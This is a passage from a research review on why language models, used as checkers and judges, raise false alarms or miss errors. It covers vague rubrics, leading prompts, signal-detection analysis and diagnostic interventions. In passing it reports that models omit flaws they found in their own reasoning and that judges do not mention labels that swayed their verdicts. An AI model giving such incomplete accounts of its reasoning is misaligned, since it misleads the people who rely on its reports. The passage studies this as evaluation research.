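| Conforming | Follow an approved style guide or standard | 67% | 50% |
| Unambiguous | Allow only one interpretation | 33% | 50% |
| Singular | State one thing | 18% | 50% |
| Necessary | Serve an actual need | 17% | 100% |
| Complete | Describe the need sufficiently | 9% | 50% |
| Appropriate | Have the right amount of detail for its level | 0% | 50% |
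| Correct | Represent the need accurately | 0% | 89% |

Vagueness seems a likely explanation for the false alarms about conformity. The criterion refers to an approved style guide that the prompt did not include, so the model had to use its own standard. Its false-alarm rate on this criterion ranged from 0% to 67% across runs, as one would expect if that standard kept changing.

The other criteria fit this explanation less well. "The right amount of detail" is also vague, but in a typical run the model raised no false alarms about it. It raised none about correctness either, mainly because it hardly ever reported a requirement as incorrect. Shefa and colleagues point out that ambiguity and poor style are visible in the wording of a requirement, while correctness and necessity depend on the purpose of the whole system. A model that mostly reacts to wording would report more problems of style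 and ambiguity, both real and invented, however precise the criteria were.

The 67% is also based on very few cases. The published rates imply that only three of the 13 requirements conformed, so the model wrongly flagged two of those three in a typical run. By the same arithmetic, it wrongly flagged three requirements as ambiguous and two as unnecessary.

When Shefa and colleagues repeated the test with the same prompt on 20 requirements that beginners had written in a classroom exercise, GPT-5's false-alarm rate across all criteria fell from 24% to 3%. The criteria were just as vague, so the difference must come from the requirements, perhaps because the beginners' mistakes were easier to distinguish from acceptable wording. The study doesn't rule out an effect of vagueness, but testing for one would require adding the style guide to the prompt and changing nothing else.

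Precise criteria do not always produce more agreement. *Autorubric* (2026) compared disagreement rates across 2,793 judgments and found an overall rate of 21.5%. The rate was 27.9% for criteria that called for critical analysis and 36.7% for criteria with a numerical threshold, but only 14.3% for criteria about depth, which sound vaguer. However, just 30 judgments involved a numerical threshold, and the criteria differed in more than their precision.

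### Clearer rubrics

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a text. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clarifying a rubric improves the verdicts of model judges. They split rubrics into clauses and had five models apply them to sample texts. An editing model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. For comparison, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

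On news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.57 after rewriting other clauses instead, so unclear wording caused some of the disagreement. But clarifying the disputed clauses brought the judges no closer to human experts, as their rank correlation with the experts was 0.50 before and 0.49 after.

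Han and Kim suggest that the editing model may have chosen an interpretation that the experts did not share. Suppose a rubric requires a summary to cover "the important points", by which the experts mean the main event. If the editing model changes this to "all names and dates", the judges will agree more often, but they will reject summaries that the experts would accept.

Clarification had no clear effect on either kind of agreement in two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of general chat. The medical test was weak because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

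A precise rule can also cause false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 model-based checkers at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each checker looks for one kind of failure in the tools' replies. The checker for excessive praise originally failed any reply with three or more phrases of praise in a short span, so it flagged replies that praised specific strengths in a student's work and then suggested corrections. Under the new rubric, a reply fails only if the praise is also clearly excessive and dominates the reply.

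The company revised most of the other rubrics too, usually to reserve a "fail" for clear and serious cases. Before the changes, the checkers raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 test cases, and 24 of them were correct. Afterwards they raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the rubrics. Rohlfs and colleagues also changed the model for some checkers and made most of them repeat each check up to five times, reporting a failure only if every run found one. Three of the four checkers that received none of the three standard rubric edits also flagged fewer cases. The team tuned the checkers on the same cases it used to test them, so precision may be lower on new cases.

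### How much to examine

There is less evidence on prompts that leave the scope open. MagicSchool had five more checkers that examined whether a reply violated any instruction in a conversation. Even after tuning, they flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases, compared with a median of 0.04% for the 21 narrower checkers. Rohlfs and colleagues now think it would be better to build a separate checker for each important instruction. However, the five checkers' scope was broad rather than undefined, so their results mainly show that it is hard to check many things at once.

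A prompt can also leave open whether to judge a text as a whole or part by part. In the study of research lemmas, GPT-5.5 accepted about twice as many proofs when it judged each one as a whole rather than part by part.

### When nothing is wrong

If a prompt asks for a list of errors and does not mention that there may be none, a model may report something trivial to complete the task. The best test of this is in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026), which gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the current conditions at a location and any official alerts from the US National Weather Service. The model had to return a main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme" and a list of ways to prepare. In the 32 cases without an alert, any severity other than "none" counted as a false alarm.

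The system's full prompt contained a sentence about this situation. If there were no alerts, the model was to say so briefly and not invent urgency. Fadurudeen added the sentence to a much sparser prompt and, separately, removed it from the full one:

| | False alarms without the sentence | False alarms with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse prompt | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 10 of 32 (31.3%) |
| Full prompt | 1 of 32 (3.1%) | 0 of 32 (0%) |

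Nothing else changed within each row, and Fadurudeen had registered the comparisons in advance, so this is good evidence that the sentence reduced false alarms in the sparse prompt. The sentence explains what to do when there is no alert, but it also discourages alarm, and either could have caused the drop.

Removing the sentence from the full prompt made almost no difference, and Fadurudeen could not identify what else was preventing false alarms there. One possibility is that the prompt's description of the "main concern" field included the example "no active alerts right now", which would have given the model an example of what to write even without the sentence.

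Most of the false alarms were mild. With the sparse prompt, the model rated 27 of the 32 cases "minor" and one "moderate". Counting only ratings of "moderate" or higher as false alarms would have cut the rate from 87.5% to 3.1%. The equivalent in error checking might be a list of petty complaints about a sound text.

The experiment covers one model and a few days in October 2026, and its only author also built the system. Judging a hazard is similar to checking for errors but not the same, because there is no text that is right or wrong. Weather can be mildly hazardous without an official alert, so some of the "minor" ratings may have been reasonable.

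### Whether to check at all

People often include a mistake in a question without knowing it. *Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that Ortegal, a district in Spain, has three municipalities, including Cerdido, and asks for the other two. Ortegal has four. GPT-4o accepted the premise and named two others, one of them wrong. When the prompt began with an instruction to check the question for mistakes, the model corrected the number and listed all four municipalities. In this example, the model had the fact available but answered wrongly because the prompt did not ask for a check.

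Zeng and colleagues tested 13 models, mostly from 2024, on flawed questions mixed with an equal number of sound ones. The prompts did not mention checking. The average F1 for detecting flaws was 47%, and the best model, Claude 3.5, reached 64%. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 from 42% to 73%, and adding three raised it to 82%, perhaps because the examples showed the model that it was supposed to check.

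GPT-4o's F1 was 73% for factual errors but only 6.5% for mistakes in spelling, grammar and punctuation. The benchmark counts an unmentioned spelling mistake as a missed error, but most people who misspell a word in a question want an answer rather than a correction. Ignoring the mistake is probably the better default, so the low score is partly due to how the benchmark defines an error.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, ran a similar test with 3,146 flawed questions, most of them with images. In one, the user asks about the anatomy of the skull but supplies a geometric diagram. On average, 14 models pointed out the flaw in 33.2% of cases. For seven of the models, Li and colleagues also measured false alarms, using 639 flawed questions and the valid originals:

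| | Flawed questions flagged | Valid questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 55.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.6% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2% | 0.9% |

The Qwen models noticed the most flaws but also objected to about a fifth of the valid inputs. If one input in 20 were flawed, which is probably closer to ordinary use, only about 14% of the largest Qwen model's objections would be correct, compared with 57% of Claude's.

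Models had noticed some of the errors they failed to report. Li and colleagues examined the written reasoning of five models and found that the models identified the flaw in their reasoning in 47% of cases, but in their final replies in only 28%. Of the flaws that appeared in the reasoning, 46% were missing from the reply, ranging from 28% for Claude to 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. In these cases, the model knew enough and reasoned well enough to find the flaw, but it answered the question as asked.

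Neither benchmark measures how much a request to check for errors would have helped, because neither tests the same models on all the questions both with and without that request. Li and colleagues tried a more formal and a shorter version of their prompt, neither of which hinted at errors. Detection changed by less than three percentage points, so changing only the style had little effect.

### Clear instructions that models break

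Models sometimes break even clear instructions. When checking summaries, for example, models reported omissions although the prompt had told them to check only the claims in the summary. A false alarm after a vague prompt therefore does not by itself show that the vagueness caused it.

Fadurudeen found a similar failure in a version of the weather system that had no access to official alerts. The prompt included an instruction to disclose this and refer users to official sources. In 69 cases with an active alert, the model disclosed it in only 12 replies and described calm conditions or no immediate threat in 31. Without the instruction, it gave this false reassurance in 26 replies, so the instruction did not reduce false reassurance.

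A model can apply a rule correctly and then return the opposite verdict. One criterion in Han and Kim's medical dataset fails any response that asks the user for more information. Given a test response that consisted only of such questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it should fail, then marked the criterion as met. Han and Kim attribute this to ambiguity, since a response meets the criterion by not doing something. But the criterion explicitly specified the value to return for a failing response, so the mistake looks more like a failure to follow the instruction.

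Adding more instructions can make such failures more common. When *What Prompts Don't Say* put every requirement into a single prompt, performance fell because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions. If a user tries to specify every requirement in a checking prompt, the model may therefore fail to follow some of them.

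## Instructions that suggest an error is there

Even a clear instruction can favor one answer. "What is wrong with this function?" presupposes a fault, unlike "Does this function work?" When researchers correctly told models that a summary contained errors, the models mostly responded by reporting more errors that weren't there. Even a prompt that only asks a model to explain its verdict and repair any fault may lead it to reject more correct work.

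### Three prompts for the same code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how the verdicts of five models changed with the prompt. They used 737 pairs of programs: 164 from HumanEval and 533 from MBPP, which are collections of short Python exercises, and 40 from QuixBugs, a collection of algorithms with known bugs. Each pair has a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. The model saw the requirement and one of the programs, without any test results, and judged whether the program met the requirement. Jin and Chen compared three prompts:

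- **Verdict only:** answer yes or no.
- **Explain:** answer yes or no, then briefly give the reason for either answer.
- **Explain and fix:** answer yes or no. If the answer is no, explain why, referring to particular lines or behaviors, and then correct the program.

Jin and Chen's term for a false alarm is "false negative". These are the results on HumanEval:

| | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, explain | False alarms, explain and fix | Missed errors, verdict only | Missed errors, explain and fix |
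|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 120 when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Its false alarm rate on MBPP rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Claude started at the same rate as GPT-4o on HumanEval but rejected only 16 more correct programs with the longest prompt.

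None of the prompts states that the program contains an error, but the explain-and-fix prompt suggests it, since two of its three steps apply only to faulty code. This can't be the whole explanation, because more than two-thirds of GPT-4o's increase appeared with the explain prompt, which asks for a reason whichever answer the model gives. Gemini and Mistral, by contrast, raised slightly fewer false alarms on HumanEval with the explain prompt than with the verdict-only one, but more when they also had to write a fix. Mistral's missed errors rose to 14.6% with the explain prompt, so asking for a reason made it more lenient.

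The smaller differences between prompts are uncertain, because the rates changed when Jin and Chen reran the explain-and-fix prompt for a later experiment on filtering out false alarms. Claude wrongly rejected 46.0% of the HumanEval programs, up from 36.0% in the earlier run. Gemini's rate fell from 34.1% to 25.0%, no higher than its rate with the verdict-only prompt. GPT-4o's rate was 70.7%, still much higher than with the verdict-only prompt.

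### The reasons models gave

The two longer prompts produced 4,190 false alarms with a stated reason. Jin and Chen sorted them by the main complaint, and four kinds made up 87.2% of the total:

- **Logic error (48.2%):** the model claims that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often without giving an input on which it would fail.
- **Added requirement (14.1%):** the model faults the program for breaking a rule that the requirement does not contain.
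- **Boundary error (13.2%):** the model claims a mistake at the edge of a range, such as "less than" where the program needs "less than or equal to".
- **Misread specification (11.7%):** the model misinterprets something the requirement does say.

Complaints about speed or style were rare, so the models mostly weren't rejecting programs over taste. But the categories only describe what the models wrote and don't show what caused the verdicts. A model might claim there was a logic error because it traced the program wrongly, or because it had already answered "no" and had to give a reason.

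Models also don't necessarily mention what influenced them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached labels to the responses that model judges were comparing, such as that a response was recent or came from an expert. The labels shifted the judges' verdicts, but the judges almost never mentioned them in their explanations. If the request for a fix caused a rejection, the model probably wouldn't mention that either.

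Jin and Chen also had GPT-4o check whether each rationale supported its verdict. GPT-4o flagged only 63 of its own nearly 3,000 rationales as contradictory or unclear. Most of its false alarms therefore came with an explanation that agreed with the verdict. In 93% of the 61 cases where GPT-4o contradicted itself, it rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. In 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, by contrast, it accepted a program while describing a defect in it.

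In a further check, GPT-4o compared the models' rationales for rightly rejecting buggy programs with the benchmark's descriptions of the bugs. Depending on the model and benchmark, the rationale matched the recorded symptom in 91% to 100% of cases but the recorded type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The symptom is often just "incorrect output", which is a safe guess for any buggy program.

The lower figures may understate how good the explanations were. In an example from Jin and Chen, a program counts the digits of a number by looping until the number reaches 12, when it should loop until 0. The model quoted the faulty condition and wrote that the loop should continue to 0. It described the error as missing logic, but the benchmark records it as a wrong value, so the rationale counted as a mismatch even though a programmer could have fixed the bug from it.

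*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and checked whether their explanations located the planted defect, regardless of what the models called it. According to two model judges, 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections did. The newer models may be better at diagnosis, but the difference in scoring probably also affected the result.

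### A verdict written before its explanation

The explain-and-fix prompt asks for the yes or no first. Language models write their output in order, so a mistake in the explanation can't have caused the verdict. GPT-4o does not produce hidden reasoning before it replies, so its extra false alarms must come from the prompt's effect on its first word. This is evidence against written reasoning as the cause of the increase, though the model may still have misjudged the program internally before it wrote anything. A verdict that did not depend on the explanation would also account for the cases in which GPT-4o rejected a program and then described it as correct.

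The argument is weaker for models that reason before they answer. Such a model may write thousands of hidden words before it answers "no". A request for a fix could lead it to look for something to repair, and a mistake in that search could cause the verdict. Farrag ran the newer models with their default reasoning settings, or at high effort for Claude Haiku 5.5, and false alarms still rose. Hidden reasoning therefore doesn't remove the effect, but the cause may not be the same as in GPT-4o. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the same model with reasoning on and off.

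In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms when the prompt asked for analysis before the verdict. One such prompt asked the model to list the program's obligations and audit each in turn. The other asked it to describe what the program should do and what it actually does, then compare the two. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 28.0% of the HumanEval programs with the audit and 14.6% with the comparison, compared with 47.6% with the verdict-only prompt and 89.0% with the explain-and-fix prompt.

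Besides changing the order, these prompts dropped the request for a fix and directed the model to the program's essential functions. The results were also mixed, as the audit raised GPT-4o's false alarms on MBPP from 36.3% to 51.7%. The study contained no buggy programs, so a prompt that led GPT-4o to accept everything would have had a perfect score.

### Vague requirements and wrong labels

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because a requirement can be so vague that a careful reviewer would reject a program labeled correct in the benchmark. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) had already noted that several HumanEval and MBPP problems have ambiguous descriptions or wrong tests. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their scoring may penalize a model for a plausible alternative reading of the requirement, but they did not measure how often this happened.

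Vague requirements alone can't explain why a model rejected more programs under one prompt than another, since the requirements and programs were the same, but they could make the effect larger. When it's unclear whether a program meets its requirements, a slight bias toward finding errors may lead the model to reject a program it would otherwise have accepted.

Farrag investigated the labels and found several problems. The code released with the original study defined the MBPP tests but never ran them. The 533 MBPP pairs also cover only 91 distinct tasks, so a single defective "correct" program could count against a model several times. After removing programs that failed stronger tests, Farrag examined the 135 remaining "correct" programs, some of them translations into Java, that at least one of the six models had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt. Of these, 77 were defective and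 29 were ambiguous cases. Farrag found no defect in only 23. (The other six kept their classification from an earlier stage of the audit.)

Correcting the labels greatly reduced the apparent number of false alarms:

| | Verdict only | Explain and fix | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
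| Farrag's models, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's models, after examining disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

After the stronger tests, Farrag removed the defective programs, which eliminated more than half of the newer models' remaining apparent false alarms. The objection therefore has some merit, but more of the disputed programs were wrong than merely ambiguous.

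Bad labels explain less of the original result. With the same labels and scoring, the newer models rejected about a third as many "correct" programs as the older models did. GPT-4o rejected 120 of HumanEval's 164 reference programs, but only 17 of the 164 failed the stronger tests. Some of the programs that passed have subtler defects, but many, and probably most, of GPT-4o's rejections were still false alarms.

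The corrected increase of 2.2 points is also open to dispute. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that models had rejected, which tends to lower false-alarm rates. Some of the defects appear only at numeric limits, such as when a number is too large for Java's integer type, and a reviewer might reasonably ignore them in a short exercise. If programs with only these defects count as correct, the increase is 3.7 points. On the other hand, Farrag removed only defective programs, so a rejection based on an ambiguous requirement still counts as a false alarm.

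Even a small increase in false alarms matters when bugs are uncommon. If 10 of 100 submitted programs are buggy, both prompts would catch nearly all ten bugs at the corrected rates, but the longer prompt would raise the number of false alarms from about three to five, lowering precision from 75% to 65%. It would also give the programmer about nine fixes that pass the tests, so it may still be worth using.

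### Separating ability from the decision threshold

A checker that rejects more programs might have become worse at telling good code from bad, or it might have started reporting errors on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two explanations. It assumes that a checker gives each item a suspicion score and reports an error if the score exceeds its decision threshold. Flawed items tend to score higher than correct ones, but the two groups' scores overlap.

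Let H be the share of flawed items that the checker reports, and F the share of correct items that it reports. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Ability, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the threshold, c, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

d′ is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. A checker that can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0. The threshold c is 0 when it lies midway between the averages, and negative when the checker reports errors more readily than that.

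These are the calculations for Claude on HumanEval:

| | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected (H) | 97.56% | 99.39% |
| Correct programs rejected (F) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| z(H) | 1.97 | 2.51 |
| z(F) | −0.64 | −0.36 |
| d′ | 2.61 | 2.87 |
| c | −0.67 | −1.07 |

Claude's threshold was lower with the explain-and-fix prompt in both runs, but the data don't show whether the longer prompt raised or lowered its ability. In the first run, ability seemed to improve slightly, but the difference was only three programs. Claude missed four bugs with the verdict-only prompt and one with the explain-and-fix prompt. In the repeat run, it missed 1.9% of the bugs and wrongly rejected 46.0% of the correct programs, which gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about −1.0.

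With the longer prompt, Claude caught three more bugs but also raised 16 more false alarms. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, as in this test, the longer prompt is better only if a missed bug is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. If one program in ten were buggy, a missed bug would have to be about 48 times as bad.

GPT-4o missed no bugs with the explain-and-fix prompt. Its c and d′ can't be calculated directly from a 100% hit rate, because z(100%) is infinite. A standard correction solves this by adding 0.5 to each count of reports and 1 to each total number of items. With the correction applied, the explain-and-fix prompt lowers GPT-4o's c from −0.65 to −1.68 and its d′ from 2.6 to 2.1.

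That apparent loss of ability may come from the formula, which assumes that the scores of flawed and correct items are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three small models answering factual questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. For the two models tuned to follow instructions, the narrower spread was roughly 0.6 times the wider one. If GPT-4o's scores for buggy programs varied more than its scores for correct ones in the same ratio, the change in threshold alone would lower its calculated d′ by about 0.5, enough to account for the whole drop.

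Researchers have also shifted models' thresholds directly. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a certain situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They altered the internal activity of four models to make them more likely to say yes, then trained the original models to imitate the altered versions. This shifted the thresholds without a significant change in ability.

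Dong and colleagues also found that a preference for one answer word can look like a strict or lenient threshold. They reversed the question for 16 models, for example by asking "Is using the tool a mistake?" For four models, apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "No". In the code experiment, "no" always means the program is faulty, so the same preference would cause false alarms. A fixed preference would affect all three prompts equally, but the explain-and-fix prompt twice includes the words "If your answer was NO", which might strengthen the preference. Asking whether the program contains an error, so that "yes" means faulty, would help show whether the false alarms come from the word preference or the threshold.

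### Verifying code or looking for violations

Some prompts suggest a fault more openly. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested whether framing changes how models judge the security of code. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ samples and 435 harmless counterparts. One version of the prompt asked the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines". Another asked it to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". These are the results for four of the models:

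| | Vulnerable code flagged, "verify" | Vulnerable code flagged, "violations" | Harmless code flagged, "verify" | Harmless code flagged, "violations" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 94% | 79% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 97% | 87% | 94% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45% | 76% | 44% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 68% | 38% | 64% |

When the prompt asked for violations, all eight models flagged more of the code that had violations and more of the code that didn't. Qwen3 Coder could hardly tell the two apart with either wording (d′ was about 0.02). Asking for violations only made it flag code more readily (c fell from 0.13 to −0.68).

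Shahriar and colleagues also tested adding a statement about consequences to the prompt, either that correctly identifying safe code avoids delays or that missing a vulnerability could lead to a security breach. With the statement about delays, the share of vulnerable code that models flagged fell by an average of 25 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. The warning about a breach made almost no difference, perhaps because a neutral request for a security review already suggests vulnerabilities about as strongly. Asking for violations, however, raised the share by 16 points over the neutral prompt.

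Across both kinds of framing and additional tests in Java and Python, the mean shift in detection was 33.2% of the detection rate with a neutral prompt. For example, if a model catches 60% of vulnerabilities with a neutral prompt, a 20-point difference between the two framings counts as a shift of 33%.

Precision hardly changed, staying between 45% and 61% for every model and framing on the C and C++ samples. Half of these samples were vulnerable, so flagging code at random would give a precision of 50%. The flat precision is therefore only weak evidence that framing doesn't reduce a model's ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code, because these models had almost no such ability under any framing. The code-review experiment is a better test of this because its models could usually tell correct programs from buggy ones.

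Asking for violations also changes the task, because code can break a secure coding guideline without being exploitable. A model that flags such code may be applying a broader standard. But the required output included a field for whether the code was vulnerable, and a violation that can't be exploited should not count as a vulnerability.

A model may also flag vulnerable code without finding its flaw. Shahriar and colleagues report this for all eight models, but their counts come from a companion test in which the prompt named the code's author. GPT-5.2 judged nine vulnerable samples safe when the prompt was neutral but flagged them when the prompt said a principal security engineer had written them. It identified the real flaw in two, was partly right about two and gave a clearly wrong reason for the other five. In one sample, duplicate names in the input could crash the program, but GPT-5.2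 reported an unsafe pointer that did not exist.

### Assurances that increase false alarms

A prompt can lower a checker's threshold even when it suggests that the work is correct. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models review restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant. Each of the 19 requests listed several criteria, such as a low price and good service, and the assistant recommended either a restaurant that met them all or one that failed a single criterion. The reviewing model also saw customer reviews, which always revealed the failure if there was one. The researchers then varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its choice:

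| Assistant's account | Bad recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Check of each criterion | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Same, with an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

False alarms rose by 21 percentage points with a detailed assurance, even though one might expect it to make the reviewer more trusting. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer account contains more claims for the reviewer to confirm, and that some models treat an unconfirmed claim as a false one. The models caught nearly every bad recommendation from the start, so the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement in ability. It also doesn't show what would happen if the errors were harder to see.

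Part of the problem in these tests was that the reviews did not identify the restaurants they described, which the models gave as the reason for about 60% of the false alarms. When the researchers added the restaurant names, the models stopped giving that reason and raised fewer false alarms. Three of the five models still raised more false alarms as the account became more detailed, while the other two, both versions of Claude Opus, showed no clear increase.

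Qwen3-Next-80B was the most affected model. Without the restaurant names, it rejected 58% of the good recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest one. Its stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so a user could not have used it to identify the false alarms.

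## How experiments separate the three causes

A wrong verdict alone doesn't show what caused it. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked five models whether definitions of software terms were correct. They took correct definitions from an international standard and made false ones by removing a phrase or replacing key words. Most of the models caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones.

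A model might reject a correct definition because it can't recall the standard, or because it recalls the standard but reasons its way to a mistaken objection. It might also be applying a different standard, since it was asked only whether the "technical definition" was correct, with no source named. Naming the standard in the prompt would test whether the unclear instruction caused the error. Adding the official wording as well would test whether missing knowledge did.

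Reading the model's rationale doesn't establish which cause produced an error either. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* audited six stages of reasoning about vulnerable code and found virtually identical error rates behind correct and incorrect verdicts. It also found errors in the reasoning about 98% of a group of safe functions that models had wrongly flagged. Those errors don't necessarily explain the false alarms. If correct verdicts come with flawed reasoning about as often, a flaw in the rationale is weak evidence of what caused the verdict.

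### Five interventions

Researchers can learn more by changing one part of the task at a time. The table shows the expected result of each change. These are inferences from how each cause works, and they assume that only one cause is present.

| Change | If a fact is missing or misapplied | If a reasoning step is faulty | If the instruction is unclear or leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the relevant fact | The verdict becomes correct | The mistake usually remains | The verdict stays the same |
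| Rephrase without adding information | A missing fact stays missing, but a misapplied one may return in some wordings | The mistake may come and go | Rewording the item does little, but rewording the request may change the verdict |
| Swap a true fact that the source lacks for a false one | The model catches the false one if it was relying on memory | Little changes | The model catches the false one if the prompt left it free to judge by truth instead of the source |
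| Reveal where the error lies | The model still can't explain or correct it | The model often can | The model can explain it but may not count it as an error |
| Remove one sentence of the prompt | The decision threshold may move, but ability doesn't improve | The same | The wrong verdict disappears if that sentence caused it |

Several cells in the table are similar, so one intervention is rarely enough to identify the cause. Some interventions also apply only to certain failures. For example, telling the model where the error is works as a test for missed errors but not for false alarms, because a correct text has no error to point to.

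### Supplying the missing fact

Supplying a fact can fail even when its absence caused the mistake. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, had seven models judge claims repeatedly without evidence. They treated a verdict as confident if it was the same every time. They then supplied accurate evidence for claims that a model had judged wrongly, and false evidence for claims that it had judged correctly. These are the results for four of the models:

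| | Confident wrong verdicts corrected | Uncertain wrong verdicts corrected | Confident correct verdicts kept despite false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 67% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 60% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 47% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 40% | 30% |

Accurate evidence corrected fewer than half of the confident mistakes in every model. Some of those mistakes probably came from wrong facts learned in training, which outweighed the evidence.

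A second test used true claims about events after the models' training cutoffs. Without evidence, the models had judged all of these claims wrongly, almost certainly in part because they lacked the knowledge. With accurate evidence, Llama 3 8B judged 97% of the claims correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash judged only 26% correctly. Gemini's failure to correct most of its errors therefore doesn't rule out missing knowledge as a cause.

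Llama's success is also less informative than it looks, because the model gave up 70% of its confident correct verdicts when given false evidence. A model that accepts whatever it reads will appear to have lacked every fact a researcher supplies. Researchers can detect this by supplying false facts as well as true ones.

Giving models a full reference solution only modestly improves their ability to find errors in mathematics. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six models to find the first wrong step in students' solutions. With the reference solution, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 63.6% on grade-school problems and from 39.3% to 43.7% on harder ones. The model had the right answer and a way to reach it, so most of the remaining failures must come from something other than not knowing the solution.

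Models seem to miss errors partly because they have difficulty comparing two solutions that are laid out differently. The researchers had each model rewrite the reference solution to follow the student's approach, then use the rewritten version to find the error. On the grade-school problems, Llama 3 70B located 42.5% of the errors with no reference, 49.5% with the original reference and 61.3% with the rewritten one. The rewriting added no facts, but it gave the model an extra round of reasoning. A model's ability to solve a problem also did not reliably predict whether it would find the student's error. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving problems, located 45.0% of the errors with no reference, 30.4% with the original reference and 19.1% with its own rewritten version, which often kept the student's mistake.

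### The rephrasing test

A model can also have a fact and fail to use it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates wrong answers that a model gives because it lacks the right answer from those it gives despite having it. Kim and colleagues propose telling the two apart by rephrasing the question and checking whether the model ever gets it right.

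Let c₀ be the original prompt for a question Q, and let V(Q) be a set of other conditions for asking it. These combine paraphrases, different instructions and different settings for the randomness of the model's output. None of them adds a hint. The response under condition c is r(c). If r(c₀) is correct, there is no error to classify. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels, where c ranges over c₀ and everything in V(Q):

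- **Semantic illusion:** r(c) is correct for at least one c.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** r(c) is correct for no c, but expresses uncertainty for at least one.
- **Confabulation:** r(c) is incorrect and expresses no uncertainty for every c.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question. People who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. However, the definition of a semantic illusion, as written, also covers a question to which the model first replied "I don't know" and later answered correctly. This fits poorly with the idea that a hallucination is a confident error.

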